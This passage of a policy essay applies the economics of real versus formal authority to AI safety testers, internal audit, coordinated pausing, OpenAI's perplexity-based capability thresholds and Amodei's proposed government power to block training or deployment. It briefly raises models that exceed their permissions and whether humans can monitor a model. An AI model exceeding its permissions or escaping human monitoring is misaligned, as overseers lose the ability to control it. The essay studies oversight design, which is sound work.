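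In their mathematical model, a boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows the answer chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she might otherwise pick something worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

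The subordinate therefore controls the decision with probability (1 − E) × e. If the boss has a 20% chance of learning the answer and the subordinate has a 90% chance, the subordinate has real authority 72% of the time, even though the boss could overrule him whenever she liked. If the boss investigated more and raised her chance to 80%, the subordinate's control would fall to 18%.

An AI safety team could have this kind of influence. If the chief executive doesn't understand a test result but trusts the testers, the testers' recommendation to wait may be enough to delay a release. Something like this may have happened when researchers' concerns reportedly delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

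But the boss approves the recommendation only if the subordinate's aims are similar enough to her own. An executive who thinks testers want to delay everything has little reason to follow their advice, however well informed they are. Advisers can also lose influence if managers believe they understand the problem themselves, as Morton Thiokol's managers did the night before the Challenger launch.

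In the economists' model, no project goes ahead when nobody knows enough. An AI company that has already chosen a launch date, however, may release its AI system unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. Testers who have not finished their work would then have less influence than the formula suggests.

The OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may have the opposite problem. It has formal authority to halt a release but relies on the company for information. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who get involved only once they receive the annual report and usually have to rubber-stamp it. A committee that first examined a model in launch week would be in a similar position. The executives presenting the launch would have real authority, and the testers might have none.

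Aghion and Tirole's work also suggests a benefit of giving testers formal authority. People investigate harder when nobody can overrule the decisions they base on their findings. A tester who could stop a launch would have more reason to spend the weekend investigating an odd result. However, executives would lose control over some decisions, including ones where the tester was wrong.

A stronger veto could leave the SSC less informed. A subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's may tell her less when she has the right to decide, because he fears how she will use the information. Executives who wanted to launch might similarly tell the SSC less if it used its veto often. The SSC would need a way to learn about problems without relying on those executives.

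### Internal audit and three lines of defence

Schuett proposes giving boards that kind of access through internal audit, a team inside the company that checks whether its risk management works. He bases this on the Three Lines Model, formerly called the Three Lines of Defence, which most listed companies use. The first line provides products and is ultimately responsible for managing their risks. The second line gives the first expert help, but also monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

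At an AI company, engineers who build and ship models would belong to the first line, and safety testers would probably belong to the second. Auditors might check whether the testers had enough time, whether executives received the results, and what happened to recommendations to delay a release, but they would not repeat the testers' experiments. They could also take reports from whistleblowers.

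In Aghion and Tirole's terms, internal audit would increase the board's real authority without changing its formal authority. That would help the SSC, which already has a veto. It would be less help to a tester who finds a fault the night before a launch, since an auditor might not examine the case until months later.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and accounting fraud is easier to define than a dangerous capability. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practice.

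*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses some practical problems, such as how much technical information auditors should see and whether outsiders can do the work without endangering confidential information. It leaves partly to future research how auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board should divide their responsibilities. A clear division is very important for stopping work, because otherwise each group might assume that another would raise the alarm.

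### Stopping together

Internal audit does not affect what rivals do. Under coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, a company whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause, and other developers would also pause related work. If they all kept to the agreement, the 80% chance that a rival would cause the same harm could fall sharply, and the delay might become worthwhile again.

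A pause like this would also give test results more power. An executive who had agreed to stop after a failed test could not treat the result as only advice without breaking a promise to competitors. But the executive would have a stronger motive to influence which tests the company ran and what counted as failing, so the testers would need protection from that pressure.

Companies might not keep the agreement, because each could gain by continuing while the others waited. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Competition law may be another obstacle, since regulators are suspicious of rivals that agree to hold back products. Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of the company's own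 safeguards, but less clearly so of a joint decision not to release models.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed shared thresholds that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before their models could pass each successive level of capability. These thresholds resemble industry-wide hold points. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

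OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

Staff can calculate perplexity without arguing about whether a model is dangerous, which partly answers the objection that halts depend on contested judgements. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how often they exceed their permissions. People would also have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether humans can monitor the model, which is closer to what testers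 worry about.

OpenAI has not proposed a figure for any threshold or said who would enforce one. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot. He has committed OpenAI to publishing its perplexity results over time, which would help outsiders see when a model was nearing a threshold. But without an enforcer, a company's own executives could still decide that its safeguards were good enough.

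### A government power to block models

In June 2026, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November proposal would also let regulators block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

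Unlike a veto inside one company, this would bind American rivals, and a regulator doesn't lose revenue when a launch is delayed. Amodei's proposal would also cover internal use more fully than a power to delay releases. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally.

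Amodei wants a legally required waiting period before a new model can help develop its successors, which an agency could order extended. Anthropic has a shorter waiting period of its own and decides for itself whether to extend it.

A regulator would have formal authority but would be further from the work than a tester, and might not know when to use that authority. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by combining the blocking power with mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. thezvi doubts that testing and audits would have enough "teeth", and worries that companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic already has a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own scaling policy.

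Speed is another problem with relying on a regulator. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. Even after Congress gave an agency the power, the agency would need time to examine each model. A regulator might therefore be suited to deciding whether a training run should begin, but somebody inside the company would still have to stop a test that went wrong at midnight.

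### Whether a blocking power would entrench the leading companies

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. One criticism is that they would protect today's leading companies. In Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers would write the rules and then "close the club behind them". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

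The criticism is more convincing for audits and legal advice than for a waiting period. Audits and legal advice cost a small company a larger share of its budget, so they could discourage new competitors from building the most capable models. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, would slow the leaders and give other companies time to catch up. Congress could also reduce the risk of entrenching the leading companies by exempting less capable models and having people outside those companies write the standards.

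Le Pogam also objects that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never discusses controlling the officials who could block it. An administration might delay a model because it disliked the company's politics. A right to challenge an order quickly, like the one contractors have against the Secretary of Energy's stop-work orders, would limit such abuse without weakening the power much.

Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think the proposal is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed permanently banning "superintelligent" AI. Under a ban, officials would not need to weigh the drawbacks of delaying such a model, but they would still need testers to find out which models were too powerful to build.
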